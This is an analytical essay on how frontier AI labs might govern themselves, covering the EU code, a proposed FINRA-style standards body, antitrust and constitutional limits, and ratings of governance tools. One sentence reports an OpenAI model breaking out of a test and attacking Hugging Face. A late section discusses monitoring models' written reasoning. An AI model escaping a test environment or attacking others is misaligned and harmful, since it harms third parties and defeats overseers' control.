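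Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models before its release. In most cases they must also let outside evaluators test the model. They must report serious incidents, within two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Meta refused to sign the code, complaining that it went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both signed the Joint Commitment in full a year later. This is consistent with the idea that companies find it easier to make promises that no regulator enforces, though a company might also benefit more from its own government's approval.

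The EU's approach has legal backing but is still incomplete. The AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that developers can now make a model more capable after training, by letting it compute for longer on each question or connecting it to other software. A threshold that counts only training calculations will miss some of these systems.

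### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. AI companies would fund the body, which would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

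*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, describes how the body would work. Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

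Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the body before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the project three days later. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

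This planned body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which could provide the check on auditors that the Joint Commitment lacks. Nobody had said how it would punish members.

This version keeps the industry funding in Hassabis's design but drops the public supervisor and the eventual legal requirement to take part. FINRA depends on both, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can overrule it and brokers can't simply quit. An AI company could apparently leave the Standards Authority if it disliked a decision.

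### The designs side by side

The table sets the AI arrangements beside those of the older industries, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who governs | Access to the firms | Penalties | What the public sees | Public supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Members' representatives | What members choose to share | None | Briefs and technical reports | None |
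| Joint Commitment | Each company | Each company's board | Auditor's access not specified | None | No duty to publish | White House task force, without powers to punish |
| Dumfries House Principles | No budget announced | No governing body announced | None | None | The principles | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Industry, in Hassabis's plan | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | None planned |
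| EU Code of Practice | Companies and the EU | European Commission | Reports on models, and powers to demand more | Fines under the AI Act | Little about individual safety tests | European Commission |
| Nuclear power (INPO) | Dues per reactor | Utilities | Two weeks on site, plus plant records | Low grades, dearer insurance | Almost nothing about single plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Aviation reporting | Government | NASA | Reports from staff | None, since reporters get protection | Reports without names | Federal Aviation Administration |
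| Brokerage (FINRA) | Members' fees and fines | Board with a public majority | Any relevant record on demand | Fines, expulsion | Disciplinary records | SEC |
| Oil drilling (Center for Offshore Safety) | Oil lobby and dues | Oil lobby | Members' own figures | No fines | Combined totals | Interior Department |

The Forum and the Joint Commitment most resemble the oil industry's center in their power over members, although the Forum is further removed from lobbying than the center is. The Standards Authority's row is mostly empty because the body did not yet exist, so it could still turn out like FINRA or like the center. Secrecy alone doesn't distinguish good designs from bad ones, since the nuclear institute is secretive too.

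### Why the laboratories want their own body

The companies' first argument for self-governance is their expertise. They employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and pay them far more than a government could. Testing also takes large amounts of computing power. Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be substantial and would "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). An agency that took years to write a rule would probably be regulating models no longer in use.

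A common body could also solve a problem that the companies can't solve separately. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company 5 if it waits alone, because customers go to its rivals, but only 1 if all of them wait. If the company values the added safety at 3, it won't wait alone but will accept a rule that makes everyone wait. Several companies have weakened their promises to pause because competitors might not pause too, an excuse they would lose if a common body could bind every company.

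With the same numbers, such an organisation needs penalties, because once the others have agreed to wait, a company that releases its model early saves the 1 and also takes some of their customers. A voluntary body can only try to stop it through embarrassment.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argued in September 2026 that self-regulation can only supplement public rules. He was the US Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions under President Biden, so he knows the industry whose self-regulation the AI laboratories want to copy. FINRA's history supports his argument. Federal law already forbade securities fraud before brokers had a self-regulatory body, and the SEC can still punish a broker when FINRA does nothing. An AI body modeled on FINRA would have no comparable federal law to supplement.

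The laboratories could reply that Congress hasn't passed such a law, so the alternative to self-regulation is no regulation. That was a fair point in the autumn of 2026, but a body that looks effective may help prevent a law, if AI pledges weaken support for one as environmental pledges did in experiments. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation was not enough. In early December he asked Congress for a separate AI regulator, according to LaCasse.

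### Who should write the tests and pay for them

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA and reporting to a public agency could work, but they worry that one organisation, funded by the companies, would do everything. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the federal standards institute on AI.

They compare the risk with that of credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that grade their bonds. Those agencies gave high grades to many mortgage securities that failed in 2008. FINRA relies on its board's public majority to avoid the problem, but the three writers warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own over time.

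They therefore want to separate three jobs from the start and fund each separately. The first, writing the specifications that define what counts as safe and tested, should use no industry money. Companies would pay for the second, shared testing equipment, through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which already runs common AI benchmarks. The third job is evaluation.

This is a good solution to the problem of the least willing member, because a company has less power to water down a standard if it can't threaten to withhold its dues. But someone else then has to pay for the specifications. Congress could cut the budget of a body that annoyed it, and some foundations have strong views of their own about AI. Shared equipment might also restore the companies' influence, because whoever builds the testing tools affects which dangers those tools can measure.

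The writers also raise some concerns that have no parallel in brokerage. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would be a very attractive target for foreign spies, and some of its findings might be military secrets. The public would learn little from the body if security agencies took control of it, but if those agencies stayed away, they might first hear about a dangerous capability from an adversary. Foreign governments might also not accept an American body funded by American companies.

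The most immediate problem is evaluators' access to models. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator who hopes to see the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Guaranteed access would remove that reason, and probably only a law can guarantee it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a market of private regulators. The government would license several bodies, and each developer could choose to submit to one of them. A developer that met its chosen body's standard would be protected from tort suits by people harmed when customers misuse its models.

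The scheme offers companies a reward for joining, which the Forum and the Joint Commitment do not. If a company expected suits over misuse to cost it 10 a year and certification cost 4, it would join without any threat. Having several bodies would also let people compare ways of testing, whereas a single regulator might keep a bad method for years.

The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they rely on a government that can recognise leniency, and he argues for private bodies partly because of the government's limits. Certification would also protect developers from misuse suits, so a certified developer would save nothing in those suits by being more careful than its certifier required, and some victims would lose their claim against the company best able to prevent the harm. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center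 for Internet and Society, takes nearly the opposite view and considers robust legal liability one of the essential ways to reduce harm from AI, Duball reports.

Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so a company would still have to answer in court if its own model broke out of a test and attacked another firm, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face.

### Is it a cartel?

On 13 September 2026, Aiden Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He doesn't object to guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

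Gomez's concern about costs is reasonable. If testing a model cost $10 million, that would be 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion a year, but 5 percent for one with sales of $200 million. Gomez does have an interest in raising the concern, and his company, Cohere, came last when SaferAI scored companies' safety frameworks. The body could largely address his concern by testing only the most capable models, which would exempt most small companies until they caught up with the leaders.

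The word "cartel" also raises a legal question. American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright but usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, so companies can generally agree on how to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon. An agreement not to release new models for three months is much riskier because it restricts supply, as a cartel does. A coordinated slowdown would require a very similar agreement.

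A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. Ten years later it upheld a case against steel companies that had filled a standards association's meeting with their supporters to keep a rival plastic product out of the electrical code. Competitors can also cooperate to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers and their association of conspiring to delay pollution controls, under an agreement that was supposed to help them develop the equipment together. They settled without admitting the accusation.

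Antitrust law restricts joint lobbying far less than it restricts agreements between competitors. In *Pennington*, a 1965 case about the coal industry, the Supreme Court held that competitors may petition the government together even if they hope to weaken their rivals. Three laboratories can therefore jointly ask Congress to delay every new model for three months, but they may break the law if they agree to the same delay among themselves.

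Ball warned that even sharing safety information could violate antitrust law if companies do it directly, and he saw a government or private intermediary as the remedy. A public supervisor would offer more protection. Courts have barred antitrust suits over some conduct that the SEC closely supervises, because the two sets of rules would conflict. By going ahead without government oversight, the laboratories gave up the chance of similar protection for the slowdown that Hassabis had in mind.

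The White House may give them some informal reassurance about antitrust. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that set the December deadlines, and the FTC enforces antitrust law. But his presence at a meeting does not give anyone immunity, and competitors such as Cohere can still sue for three times their losses.

Based on what was public by December 2026, the charge was premature. The three companies were planning a standards body, and nobody had shown that they had agreed on prices or release dates. In September, though, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported Amodei's call for slower development. These statements don't prove an agreement, but an antitrust lawyer would want to know what the executives were saying in private.

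### Limits in the Constitution

A body with real power over companies would face a different legal limit, because Congress may not give government power to private people without adequate public supervision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners, fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. FINRA's powers depend on the SEC's control over its decisions, and the 2024 ruling in favour of Alpine Securities suggests that some of those powers go too far even with that control. Appeals courts have also disagreed about whether a private authority that Congress set up to police horse racing is constitutional.

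Kevin Frazier, the scholar who recommended the 1955 hearings as a model, addresses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He first argues for delegation on the grounds that the government has less expertise than the laboratories, its procedures are slow, and other nations might accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. He considers this argument serious but incomplete, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and its advocates may underrate the constitutional barriers.

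A purely voluntary Standards Authority would largely avoid those barriers because it would exercise no government power. Without that power, it also couldn't keep a dangerous model off the market. If Congress gave it that power without a strong supervisor, companies could challenge the law as unconstitutional. If its members agreed privately to hold models back, competitors could challenge the agreement under antitrust law. Both problems are much smaller for a private body supervised by a public agency that can overrule it, which is roughly the arrangement that stalled in Washington.

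### What companies can do without a law

Ansari's paper helps to show how much self-regulation could achieve on its own. It rates how useful twenty tools for governing AI models after their release would be in four settings: national law, international agreements, self-regulation by AI companies, and rules that cloud platforms impose on their customers. Self-regulation here means that companies set their own standards without independent certification.

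| Setting | Main tool | Supporting tool | No use | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreements between countries | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The twelve supporting tools are mostly measures that large companies already take for commercial reasons, such as verifying customers' accounts, limiting how fast they can use a model, filtering its answers and cutting off abusers. A voluntary agreement can make these measures a shared minimum, but it won't add much to them.

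The main tool is access to a model's reasoning. Many models write out their steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check those steps for signs of trouble. Ansari thinks companies can agree on this access better than legislators can require it, because each company handles it differently. Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose among three ways of displaying the reasoning, while OpenAI shows only summaries. But a company may hide the full text to keep competitors from copying its model, so even this agreement would hurt some members more than others.

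The three impossible tools are all technical proofs that use secure hardware or cryptography to show, for instance, which model produced an answer and that nobody tampered with it. Such a proof is of little use unless an independent authority vouches for it, and companies that set their own standards can't be that authority.

Ansari leaves out arrangements with accredited laboratories or independent auditors and says these could change the result. A Standards Authority that certified auditors might therefore make the three proofs possible. This would take time, because only the hardware-based method of confirming which model is running is close to commercial use. The other two need perhaps five to ten years of research.

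The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person checked seven of the twenty tools and agreed exactly on five, but that check covered how ready the tools were, not how they would work in each setting. Self-regulation also scores low partly because it is defined as having no certifier.

A certifier would not help with models that anyone can download. Users can run them on their own computers and retrain them to remove the safeguards, and a self-regulatory body has no authority over people who never joined it. Cloud platforms have the most tools in Ansari's ratings, but they also lose most of them once the model runs on somebody's own machine.
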